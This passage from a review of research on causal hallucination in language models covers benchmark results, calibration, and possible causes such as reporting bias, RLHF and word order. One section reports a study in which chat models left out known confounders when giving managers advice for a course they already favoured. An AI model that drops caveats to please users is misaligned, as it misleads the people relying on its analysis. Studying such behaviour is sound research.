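
| How the pair is related in the graph | Questions | False-positive rate | Share of all false positives | False positives with stated confidence of 80 or more |
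|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect cause | 161,520 | 40.0% | 9.1% | 80.8% |
| Reversed direct cause | 29,559 | 36.0% | 1.5% | 84.6% |
| Neither | 2,256,303 | 28.2% | 89.4% | 78.4% |

The paper stresses that indirect and reversed pairs have the higher rates, and concludes that the models pick up causal relatedness but often get its directness or direction wrong. The counts also support a less charitable reading, because skipped steps and reversed single arrows account for only about a tenth of the false positives. The rest fall in the last row, though that row still contains some related pairs, such as two variables with a common cause, or a remote effect offered as the cause.

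It is less clear that a bias towards "Yes" produced these errors. The paper's main evidence of over-prediction is that recall exceeded precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph. But recall is higher than precision whenever a model draws more arrows than the graph contains. Where true causes are rare, as they were in Causal-TimeBank, even an unbiased model will draw too many. For example, if 10 of 1,000 pairs are direct causes, a model that gets 80% of the direct causes and 80% of the other pairs right has a CHR of zero. It finds 8 of the 10 arrows and adds 198 false ones, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 4%.

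The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of the CHR on Munin1. This graph has 186 × 185 = 34,410 ordered pairs, so with 12 models and five styles of prompt it supplies about 2.06 million of the 2.5 million questions, and the overall false-positive rate of 29% should be close to its own. Mean recall on Munin1 was about 47%, which gives a CHR of roughly 47 + 29 − 100 = −24 percentage points, a lean towards "No". The d′ is about 0.5, compared with 1.4 for GPT-4 on EventStoryLine, although averaging over models with different thresholds makes the 0.5 somewhat too low. The models wrongly reported many causes on Munin1 because they could barely tell causes from non-causes. Its variables have code-like names, and few texts discuss its subject, the electrical testing of muscles and nerves.

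Averages also hide large differences between models. When the question came with definitions of the variables, Gemma 4 31B found 82% of the true arrows across four of the graphs, and Llama 3.3 70B found 8%. For these and two other models, the paper then replaced separate questions about each direction with a choice of three answers: A causes B, B causes A, or no direct link. Llama 3.3's recall rose from 8% to 80%, but on Munin1 it drew an arrow for 91% of the pairs that had none. Phi-4, a smaller model of about the same age, did so for 13%. A model that draws few arrows in one format can draw many false ones in another, so a single false-positive rate reflects the question as much as the model.

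Larger models did only a little better. On the COVID graph, average precision rose from 26% for models with 4 to 14 billion weights to 41% for those with 31 to 72 billion. On Munin1 it stayed at 1.8%. The biggest gain was on AsiaM, but there were signs that five of the models may have seen that graph in training.

A false answer does less harm if the model signals doubt, but about four in five of these models' false positives came with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 when confidence is uninformative. It was 0.36 for the smaller models and 0.45 for the larger ones, so wrong answers tended to carry more confidence than right ones. This may partly reflect a misunderstanding of what the confidence number should measure. When a model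 answers "No" and adds "10", the 10 may be the estimated probability of a causal link rather than confidence in the "No".

Agreement among the five prompts was a better guide than stated confidence, though with only six graphs the difference was not statistically significant. For the larger models, the share of prompts that gave the same answer had an AUROC of 0.77. Keeping only arrows that at least four prompts supported removed nearly half of the arrows and raised precision from 25% to 33%, with almost no change in F1. Two thirds of the remaining arrows were still absent from the published graphs, though some of these may be real causal links that the graphs omit.

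### Records of patients

With data in front of it, a model no longer has to rely on what it remembers about the subject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, borrowed a task that psychologists have long used to study superstition and faith in useless remedies. The participant reads about a series of patients, each of whom did or did not take a medicine and did or did not recover, and then rates how effective the medicine is. In their example, the totals are:

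| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

Forty people took the pill and got better, which sounds encouraging until one looks at the second row. The usual measure of contingency is the difference between the two recovery rates:

ΔP = P(recovery | pill) − P(recovery | no pill) = 40/100 − 40/100 = 0

Psychologists use the term "null contingency" for cases where patients are just as likely to recover without the treatment as with it. Carro and colleagues generated 1,000 such cases with 20 to 100 patients each, and presented each case as a list of sentences, one per patient. The prompt asked the model to act as a hospital doctor judging an experimental drug or, if the treatment came from alternative medicine, as a medical researcher. The model had to reply with a number from 0 to 100, where 0 means non-effective, 50 quite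 effective and 100 totally effective. They ran each case ten times on three models from 2024.

| Model | Median rating | Share of zero ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues count any rating above 0 as a sign of the illusion, which is too strict. If ten patients took a drug and ten did not, and four in each group recovered, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 43 percentage points either way. Even with 100 patients in each group and the same recovery rate, it is about 14. Equal recovery rates in a small sample give no evidence that the drug works, but they don't prove that it doesn't, and the scale has no option for "I can't tell". The paper's significance tests don't justify the cutoff either. They reject the hypothesis that the ratings centre on 0, but no rating can fall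 below 0, so any scatter raises the centre.

Carro and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that language models may avoid the ends of a scale. This would explain answers of 5 or 10 where the correct answer is 0, but not GPT-4o-mini's median of 75.7, which is hard to read as anything but a claim that the drug works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result is less clear, since 50 is the middle of the scale and a model might give that answer by default, whatever its label says. The same is true of many of Gemini's ratings.

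Prior knowledge of the drugs did not drive the ratings. A quarter of the categories paired established medicines with the illnesses they treat, such as paracetamol and fever, and a model might reasonably give this knowledge more weight than a short list of patients. But the ratings were no lower, and if anything slightly higher, for invented names such as "Glimber medicine" and for the placeholder "Medicine Y".

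All 1,000 cases were null, which is a more serious gap than the lack of a human control group. Without cases in which the drug helped, the experiment can measure GPT-4o-mini's tendency to assert causes, but not whether it rates a useless drug lower than an effective one. People are prone to the same illusion, and a human control group would show whether models are worse, but a rating of 75 would be wrong even if people gave it too.

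The models also had to give a number without first writing out any reasoning. To answer well, a model has to sort up to 100 sentences into four groups, count them, and compare two fractions. The errors may therefore come as much from arithmetic the models had no room to do as from a wrong idea of what the totals mean. Current models commonly reason at length before they answer, and many can run code, which makes the counting trivial. These results are a poor guide to how such a model would handle the thirty-day diary of coffee and sleep, though a better one to a quick reply from a cheap model.

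### Ambiguous stories

GPT-5.2 is the newest chat model with a published result that directly concerns unsupported causes. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models and 100 people two short stories in which events might be connected but nothing proves it. One story involves a surge of emails and a decision about a promotion, and the other involves visits by business owners and a rise in prices. Participants rated how connected the events were from 1 to 7, with 4 marked "uncertain".

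People gave an average rating of 4.34, while GPT-5.2 gave 6.24. The earlier OpenAI models show no steady improvement. GPT-3.5 gave 4.44, GPT-4o from 2024 gave 5.89, and GPT-5 from August 2025 gave 5.54. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from April 2025, gave the highest rating, 6.46. A small model that DeepSeek derived from Llama gave the lowest, 4.14, which did not differ significantly from the midpoint.

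Mai and colleagues treat every average above 4 as an illusion because the stories contain suggestive coincidences and no decisive evidence. But a suggestive coincidence still raises the chance of a connection. If a colleague exchanges an unusual number of emails with the boss just before a promotion falls through, a reader who moves from 4 to 5 has not made a mistake. Readers also expect a storyteller to mention things for a reason. Unlike in the pill problem, the right rating for these stories can't be calculated, so the midpoint is a convention.

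The control versions of the stories avoid this difficulty. In one version, the timing is evidence against a link because the promotion decision comes before the emails and the pricing decisions come before the visits. In another, records show that the colleague influenced the promotion committee and that the owners agreed on the increases. The last column below shows the rating of the ambiguous story on a scale from 0%, the rating of the version with evidence against a link, to 100%, the rating of the version with proof.

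| Model | Evidence against | Ambiguous | Direct evidence | Position of the ambiguous story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 | 83% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B (2024) | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 | 83% |

GPT-5.2 does take evidence into account, since its rating fell to 2.55 when the order of events ruled out the obvious link. But it rates ambiguous and well-documented links too close together. Documentary evidence of influence moved its rating by only 0.74 points, a fifth as much as the change from contrary to ambiguous evidence. In 2023, GPT-4 showed a similar pattern on news sentences. It distinguished causal from non-causal sentences well but had a low threshold for calling a sentence causal. Not all models do this, as Qwen2.5 rated the ambiguous story near the middle of the scale.

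These averages look more precise than they are. The reported standard error for GPT-5.2 is 0.03, but it comes from giving the model the same two stories 100 times. It shows that GPT-5.2 rates those stories consistently, but it can't be used to predict how the model would rate a third. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning lowered the models' average rating, but it was still 11% above the human average.

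Mai and colleagues also ran two tasks in which participants chose between groups. In one, participants read 39 statements about two communities of animals and then picked a teammate from one of the communities. The larger community had 18 good reports and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, so 69% of the reports were good in both. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 12% of the time. The other task had the same design, but participants chose which of two companies to invest in. GPT-5.2 chose the smaller company 43% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split and is close to the human figure of 40%.

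Mai and colleagues interpret a preference for the larger group as an unsupported association between being frequent and being good, but the preference can be sensible. Twenty-six reports are better evidence of a community's character than thirteen, and someone who dislikes risk will choose the community they know more about. Because the task forces a choice, even a slight preference can produce a split of 88% to 12%. The researchers also discarded replies that made no choice, though refusing to choose is arguably the best reply when the proportions are equal.

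Another variant gave the larger community a slightly worse record, with 16 good reports and 8 bad (67% good), against 9 and 4 (69%) for the smaller one. GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller community only 31% of the time. This is not necessarily an error. A cautious reader might start by assuming that communities are about half good, and give that assumption the weight of ten reports, five of each kind. The estimates would then be (16 + 5) / (24 + 10) = 61.8% for the larger community and (9 + 5) / (13 + 10) = 60.9% for the smaller. The larger community's estimate is higher because it has more reports to move it away from one half. When both communities had 13 reports and one had a clearly better record, GPT-5.2 usually chose the better one. Choosing a teammate doesn't involve claiming that one thing caused another, so only the study's two stories bear on causal hallucination.

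Similar errors occur when the events are on video. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EgoSPARK*, used recordings of everyday activities filmed from the point of view of the person doing them. Models had to say whether an earlier action caused or enabled a later one, as pouring milk into a cup enables stirring it into the coffee. Even with a correct list of the events, three open models from about the past year linked most of the pairs that human annotators had left unlinked:

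| Model | Unlinked pairs that share a tool or object | Other unlinked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 54% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 81% | 58% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 94% | 73% |

For Cosmos-Reason2 and GLM-4.6V-Flash, the shared object still made a significant difference after Kim and colleagues controlled for how close together the events were and how similar their descriptions were. Using the same knife twice is weak evidence that the first use made the second possible. But "enabled" is a broad term for events in a kitchen, so a generous reader might accept some links that the annotators rejected.

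### Tests that point the other way

Some studies find that models reason more rigorously about causes than people do. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, with 48 university students. Every question concerned two independent causes of one effect. In the sleep diary example, coffee and a noisy party next door can each cause a bad night.

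If the causes are independent, learning that there was a party should not change anyone's estimate of whether the woman drank coffee. People tend to change it anyway, as if causes of the same thing went together. Dettki and colleagues measured this error as the difference between two judgements:

MV = | P(coffee | party) − P(coffee | no party) |

The effect was close to zero for most models, while the students showed a clear one. The models also did better on what psychologists call "explaining away". If the woman has had a bad night, learning about a party should make coffee a less likely cause. The students lowered their estimates by only about 10 percentage points, while most models lowered theirs by much more.

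In this respect the models saw fewer connections that weren't there. But the prompt told them what caused what, so the test shows that they can reason from a stated causal graph, which is a different skill from deciding whether one variable causes another. A model could get a perfect score and still claim a causal link between any two variables it is asked about.

Another result from the same experiment is less reassuring. Dettki and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each model's answers, in which every cause that is present gets its own chance to produce the effect:

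P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the chances that each cause brings about the effect, and b is the chance that something unmentioned does. With m₁ = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the chance of a bad night is 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 68% after coffee without a party, and 20% after an evening with neither. Most models behaved as though the strengths were higher and b lower than the students assumed. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost as though a stated cause always produced the effect and nothing else could.

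The prompt gave no values for these quantities, so no choice of values is wrong. But assuming that unmentioned causes do not exist would still be a problem in ordinary questions. Someone who asks whether coffee ruined her sleep rarely lists everything else that might have, so a model that made this assumption would be left with coffee as the only possible cause.

A model can also reject causal claims that the evidence supports, an error that Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) call the "Skepticism Trap". Their benchmark, *CausalT5k*, has more than 5,000 cases and separates this error from accepting unsupported claims. Its "sheep" are claims that rest on sound evidence, such as a randomised trial or a lottery that assigned people to a treatment. Its "wolves" contain traps, such as a common cause, a reversed direction or a sample that includes only survivors. They also describe a gap between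 detecting a flaw and acting on it, where a model correctly names a confounder but still concludes that the causal claim is probably true. A grader therefore has to check the verdict as well as the reasoning, because an answer that seems cautious can still end in a causal hallucination.

### What the current models have shown

The studies that include the newest models cover only related questions. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on their videos. For 61% of the event pairs it located, the model correctly labelled whether the first event caused, enabled or merely preceded the second. In the answer key, the first event merely precedes the second in about 69% of all pairs. If the pairs the model located had the same mix, it would have scored higher by labelling every pair "merely preceding". The 61% figure does not separate invented links from missed ones or from confusion between "causes"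 and "enables".

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on tasks built around misleading correlations. The models worked as agents, meaning that they could choose their own experiments, and had to design a drone that survives its missions. In one scenario, a working antenna gives the drone away to enemy radar, so drones with intact antennas get shot down. The drones that return mostly have damaged antennas, which wrongly suggests that antennas need more armour. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, reached a survival rate of 68%, compared with 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. Only 5% to 7% of all sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the final report. That score measures understanding more than hallucination, because a poor report can omit the true cause without asserting a false one.

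The most encouraging results for current models come from *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026). Each task hides a causal model behind a realistic description, and the agent can either ask for passive observations or set a variable and see what happens. One part of the benchmark has 50 fairly simple questions, including yes-or-no questions about whether one variable affects another. In a set-up that split the work into planning, analysis and interpretation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered all 50 correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 98% correctly. The perfect scores show that Sonnet and Haiku did not invent causes when the question was spelled out and they could run the experiment that settles it.

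GPT-6 Astra scored 62% and GPT-6.1 Sol 66% on the same questions, below some much older models. The low scores may reflect the set-up more than the models' causal judgement, because agents had only four turns and scored zero on any question where they gave up or gave an unreadable answer. On the benchmark's harder questions, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 41% to 77% when it worked from a single prompt and could run code.

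The order reversed when the agents had to choose their own experiments. In the other part of ACED, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to discover why. It has about 25 controls to work with, and some of the measured signals are decoys that move with the output because they share a cause with it. To succeed, the agent must both repair the system and explain the mechanism correctly. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

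Across all the models, only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct explanation. The other explanations named the wrong signal as the mark of the hidden cause, failed to list some decoys, or reversed the direction of an effect. An agent that fails to list a decoy has not necessarily called it a cause, so these results do not give a false-positive rate. But an engineer who reads a wrong explanation after a successful repair has good reason to believe it, and may adjust the wrong thing the next time the output drops.

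## Why would a chat model assume causes?

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for ChatGPT's lean towards "Yes". The texts it learned from mention causes far more often than the absence of causes, and later training, particularly RLHF, may have made the lean worse. Other possible explanations are general tendencies to say yes, to invent explanations, and to treat whatever comes first as the cause. Several of these could apply at once. Each must also fit exceptions such as text-davinci-002, which leaned towards "Yes" on news sentences but strongly towards "No" on e-CARE, although the question was almost the same.

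### What people write down

Gao and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is good at recognising causal pairs of events and poor at recognising non-causal ones because people write about causal links far more often than they write about the lack of one. A reporter may write that a storm led to a power cut, but would hardly ever write that it had nothing to do with a bank robbery the same day. Models can pick up an imbalance in their training data, as the small models that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on mostly non-causal examples leaned towards "No".

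If the explanation is right, a model trained on more denials of a causal link should assert that link less often. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, using OLMo-7b-Instruct, whose training text is public. They made up 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke" and inserted each one 1,000 times into ordinary documents. They then added 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 statements of the form "X does not cause Y" and fine-tuned the model on the documents. The more denials the documents contained, the less often the model answered "Yes" when asked repeatedly whether X causes Y.

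That experiment shows the effect of denying one particular link. For reporting bias to be the explanation, a general shortage of denials would have to make a model say "Yes" to pairs it has never read about. Feng and colleagues also searched two training collections and found correct causal statements about 12 times as often as incorrect ones. In one collection, "smoking causes lung cancer" appeared 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. But both statements assert a cause. Measuring reporting bias would require counting how often texts say that two things are unrelated.

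In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) report a result that seems at first to rule out the training text as the explanation. They gave seven older open models sentences from medical abstracts and asked whether each one stated a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Half the sentences came from The Pile, a public text collection that six of the models had trained on, and half came from abstracts published later. Accuracy on the two halves differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. They conclude that the models lack a structured representation of causes, and that more exposure to examples would not help.

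However, the six models trained on The Pile scored between 17.5% and 25.1%, and guessing would score 25%. A model that can't do a task at all won't do it better on familiar sentences. Reporting bias also concerns the overall mix of texts, which should affect answers about new sentences as much as old ones, so it predicts equal accuracy. The answers the models favoured matter more. On average, the seven models recognised 31% of the direct causes and 22% of the sentences with no relationship. That is a slight lean in the predicted direction, although they recognised only 19% of the conditional causes.

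The larger difficulty is that reporting bias should change slowly, yet the Causal Hallucination Rate on e-CARE went from −77 percentage points for text-davinci-002 to +27 for GPT-4. Reporting bias may give every model some initial bias, but something in how OpenAI built the later models must have changed it.

### Training on what people prefer

Gao and colleagues suspected that RLHF leads chat models to assume causes. They couldn't inspect OpenAI's training, so they applied RLHF to FLAN-T5-Large, a small open model, using a public set of human preferences from Anthropic. The table gives the percentages of causal and non-causal pairs that the model got right, and the d′ calculated from them.

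| Dataset | Before RLHF | After RLHF | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventStoryLine | 91.1 / 18.6 | 97.9 / 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Causal-TimeBank | 82.6 / 23.0 | 99.0 / 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MAVEN-ERE | 93.5 / 12.8 | 99.4 / 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The model was already poor at identifying causes, and after the training it answered "Yes" to nearly everything. GPT-4, by contrast, had a low threshold for answering "Yes" but discriminated fairly well. The result looks more like a small model that the training damaged. Gao and colleagues compare the model only with its earlier version, so it is unclear whether the preferences caused the change or whether any further training of the same length would have.

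Gao and colleagues point to two features of the preference data. "Yes" is about twice as common as "no" in the preferred answers, and only 10.29% of the "Why" questions contain the word "not". Neither is strong evidence. RLHF rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one, so the surplus of "yes" matters only if it is smaller in the rejected answers, and they give no count for those. A "Why" question that contains "not", such as "Why did she not sleep?", still assumes a cause.

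OpenAI's models are a better test because, according to Gao and colleagues, text-davinci-003 is text-davinci-002 with RLHF added. Accuracy on the non-causal pairs in EventStoryLine rose from 43.1% to 67.7% after RLHF, the opposite of what happened to FLAN-T5-Large. On e-CARE, it fell from 95.2% to 86.4%. The next table shows how many percentage points each training step added to the CHR.

| Training step | EventStoryLine | Causal-TimeBank | MAVEN-ERE | COPA | e-CARE |
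|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (text-davinci-002 to 003) | −30.2 | −40.8 | −50.2 | +34.9 | +31.3 |
| Conversations (text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo) | +19.1 | +35.1 | +35.8 | +55.0 | +54.0 |

RLHF brought the CHR closer to zero on all five datasets, reducing a lean towards "Yes" on three and a lean towards "No" on two. Further training on conversations then raised it on all five. Gao and colleagues describe ChatGPT as growing more inclined to see causes with each upgrade, but the upgrades they compare start from text-davinci-003, which had already been through RLHF. Their figures therefore suggest that the conversational training contributed much more to this tendency than RLHF did. OpenAI has not published the details of either step, and the conversational training may have included more learning from preferences.

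Training a model to follow instructions can also make it more confident without making it more accurate. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues compared Pythia with Dolly, an instruction-tuned version of Pythia. For the versions with 7 billion weights, accuracy stayed at about 25%, while the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 13 to 36 percentage points.

More recent evidence concerns helpfulness, which training on preferences rewards. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models six sets of business figures that could not establish a cause. In one set, firms that had adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, but they may also have differed from other firms in size or industry. The models named a specific alternative explanation in 92% to 100% of their answers when asked to examine the figures academically "from the perspective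 of causal relationships", but in 7% to 18% when asked for advice that a manager could present at a meeting.

Nearly all the remaining caution came from one scenario, in which the user asked "How should we judge this?" In the other five, the user already had a course of action in mind, and only 1 answer in 200 named an alternative explanation. The models could evidently identify confounding but left it out. That fits the idea that training for helpfulness leads models to supply the argument the user wants. But the study included no model without such training, and a human consultant might also omit such doubts. The academic prompt explicitly asked for causal scrutiny, so its results show only what the models can do when asked.

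Later training can also push a model the other way. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims about associations, the simplest level of the test. On questions about what would have happened otherwise, GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time, even when the case had a definite answer. The paper attributes this hedging to safety training. The same model, however, inferred strong connections in Mai and colleagues' ambiguous stories, so preference training does not push models in one consistent direction.

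### A habit of saying yes

People who answer surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which researchers call acquiescence. If chat models do the same, causal hallucination may have little to do with causes, and a model would be just as likely to answer "Yes" if asked whether two events were unrelated. In Gao and colleagues' main tests, "Yes" always meant a cause, so the tests can't distinguish a tendency to assume causes from a tendency to answer "Yes".

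Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about 3,400 English questions on legal texts in several wordings, and concluded that the models lean towards "no" whatever "no" means. This conclusion is doubtful because Braun compares the number of "no" answers in each wording with how often the model picked the second of two options in a neutral version. For the wording "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", a "no" means that the clause is valid, which was the first option. When the "no" answers are compared with the first option instead, every model said "no" less often than its neutral answers implied.

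Two of Braun's wordings allow a simpler check. Someone who answers consistently will say "Yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so "Yes" should make up half of the answers across both wordings. Braun's counts give the following shares of "Yes" answers.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree" | "Yes" over both |
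|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

On this reading, the four open models tend to say yes, and GPT-4o does not, at least in English (in Polish, it said yes 66% of the time). Some of the extra yes answers may come from models having trouble with the word "disagree". Even if none do, the tendency is too weak to explain the results on causes. Given equal numbers of causal and non-causal pairs from EventStoryLine, Llama 3.1 8B would say "Yes" to 80% of them, compared with 63% here.

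Comparing two causal tests gives stronger evidence against this explanation. In *CLEAR-3K*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2025) collected some 3,000 school exam questions that pair an assertion with a reason, and asked 21 open models whether the reason explains the assertion. One non-causal pair asserts that the cerebellum coordinates movement and gives as the reason that the medulla oblongata regulates coughing and sneezing. Both statements are true, but the second does not explain the first. Three of the models also appear in Zhao and Yan's results on news sentences. The table shows the percentage of causal pairs and then of non-causal pairs that each model got right, counting only exam questions in which both statements are true.

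| Model | News sentences | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 93.8 / 17.4 | 12 / 87 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94.7 / 11.2 | 39 / 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3 / 28.7 | 70 / 68 |

The smallest model has a CHR of +76 on one test and −75 on the other. Neither a fixed preference for the word "yes" nor reporting bias in the training texts can explain both scores, since the same model took both tests. The tests differed in their material, the wording of the question and the form of the answer, and any of these may have shifted the model's threshold for assuming a cause. Signs of a tendency to assume causes also appear when the model can't answer "yes". GPT-4o-mini rated useless medicines as effective on a numerical scale.

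In CLEAR-3K, larger models accepted explanations more readily. The CHR of the Qwen2.5 family rose from −46 with half a billion weights to +21 with 72 billion. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that larger models detect that two statements are related but get no better at telling whether one explains the other. Their figures don't support this, because d′, which measures how well a model tells real explanations from false ones, rose from 0 to about 1.5 over the same range.

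Liu and colleagues propose another explanation, that models mistake similarity of meaning for causation. For Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, the non-causal pairs it wrongly accepted had an average similarity of 0.571, compared with 0.547 for those it rightly rejected. The difference is real but small, less than a third of the usual spread between pairs. Similarity is also a reasonable clue, because the pairs that were true explanations were more alike too. It may decide some close cases, but it doesn't explain most of the errors.

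### Good explanations for bad links

Skill at explaining causes can't be the only reason chat models assume them. GPT-4 explains real causes almost as well as people do, and a model with that skill might come up with a story connecting any two events and then accept it as true. If so, models that explain better should also invent more causes. But three models with about the same skill differed widely in how much they leaned toward assuming causes. On the e-CARE dataset, human judges accepted 83% of the explanations from text-davinci-003, 82% of those from gpt-3.5-turbo and 85% of those from GPT-4, based on 100 explanations from each. The models' CHRs on that dataset were −45, +9 and +27, respectively.

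Gao and colleagues also sorted 100 errors from each model by what had gone wrong in its written reasoning. They found these faults on EventStoryLine:

| Fault in the reasoning | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented a condition to establish a cause | 31 | 39 | 45 |
| Misunderstood how events relate in time or as parts of one another | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| Mistook which events the question was about | 15 | 11 | 13 |
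| Relied on false general knowledge | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Other | 23 | 18 | 17 |

Invented conditions were the most common error in every model. The Detroit answer, for example, invents an "intimidating situation" that made the gunman flee. Gao and colleagues suggest that training on dialogue taught the later models to give longer, more wandering answers that stray from the text. That would fit the jump in CHR after this training, but the evidence is weak. With 100 errors per model, the rise from 31 to 45 only just exceeds what chance could produce. These figures are also shares of each model's errors, so if a model makes fewer general-knowledge errors, its other errors make up a larger share.

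It is also unclear whether the story leads the model to answer "Yes" or is written to justify that answer. GPT-4 called most of the non-causal pairs in EventStoryLine causal even when it answered without writing out any reasoning, so the bias toward causal answers doesn't depend on a written explanation, though writing one may add errors.

The two could still be linked if both draw on the same knowledge. Gao and colleagues propose that the model's training text covers so many causes that the model can associate most pairs of events with some setting in which one would cause the other, and that it fails to account for whether the text it is given describes that setting. Feng and colleagues took well-attested causal relations from CauseNet, a database of causal claims found on the web, and had GPT-4o write scenarios that weaken each one. For instance, rain causes flooding, but light rain in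 a city with good drains may not. GPT-4o answered "Yes" to 98% of the relations without a scenario, and still answered "Yes" to 60% with a weakening scenario.

One would expect this from a model that carries a familiar link into a setting where it doesn't hold. But some of those answers may be right, because a scenario that makes flooding less likely doesn't rule it out. The model also didn't ignore the scenarios, which made a large difference to its answers.

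### What comes first

People often infer that one event caused another because it happened earlier, an error called the *post hoc* fallacy. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) looked for this error in Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023. They invented 100 events with names such as "event10", so the models could not have read about them, and fine-tuned the models on thousands of short texts saying which event came before which. They then tested whether a model rated it most likely that X caused Y, that Y caused X, or that there was no causal relation. A model choosing at random would pick each option a third of the time.

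The smallest model, with 7 billion weights, learned something even cruder than the fallacy. It learned the order of the words and nothing about time. When X always happened before Y and the training texts always mentioned X first ("X preceded Y"), the model inferred that X caused Y in 93% of cases if the test sentence also put X first ("X causes Y"), and in 2% if it put Y first ("Y is caused by X"). When the training texts stated the same facts the other way round ("Y followed X"), the results were 0% and 100%. The versions with 13 and 70 billion weights also learned only the word order.

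This habit probably has some basis in ordinary writing. Joshi and colleagues searched The Pile for 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking and cancer. When the two terms appeared close together, the cause came first 61% of the time, which is a weak regularity. The models' habit was also weak, since reversing the order of events in a tenth of the training texts was enough to reduce it.

Once the texts mentioned the events in mixed order, models of all three sizes committed the *post hoc* fallacy. They concluded that the earlier event caused the later one more often than chance would explain, and the largest model did so most often. The models also correctly concluded that a later event can't cause an earlier one. The 7-billion-parameter model got this right in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

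Joshi and colleagues generated the texts from a hidden graph in which all the pairs in the fallacy test were causally linked. The models' conclusions were therefore true but unsupported, because they had read nothing about the events except their order. The experiment also concerns what a model learns during training, which may differ from how it reads a passage in a prompt. The results are too old to describe current models, and the finding about size comes from comparing three versions of one old model family. In Mai and colleagues' stories, GPT-5.2 correctly used time as evidence against a cause. Its high rating of the ambiguous versions suggests that it may also treat the right order as enough evidence for a cause, but this is harder to tell.

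### Are language models causal parrots?

Behind these explanations is a dispute about whether a language model can judge causes at all. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that it can't, and that its correct answers repeat what people have written. One of their examples is that countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. National wealth could explain both. They write this as two equations, in which the E terms stand for everything else that affects each quantity:

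chocolate = wealth + E₁

laureates = 2 × wealth + E₂

A set of equations like this is a structural causal model. It specifies what determines each quantity, and therefore what would happen if someone changed one of them. In this model, handing out chocolate would not change the number of laureates. But if nobody has recorded wealth, a model in which chocolate itself produces laureates also fits the data. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that observations cannot, in general, distinguish between such models without further assumptions about causes.

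Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are repeating causal facts from their training text. This would explain how a model that only observes text could answer such questions reliably, which the theorem seems to rule out. For example, an encyclopedia states that temperature falls with altitude, which somebody established by measurement. A model can learn that sentence as a pattern of words and repeat it when asked. It thus picks up "correlations of causal facts" without working out any cause for itself. To formalise this, they define a "meta" causal model whose variables are themselves facts about other causal models.

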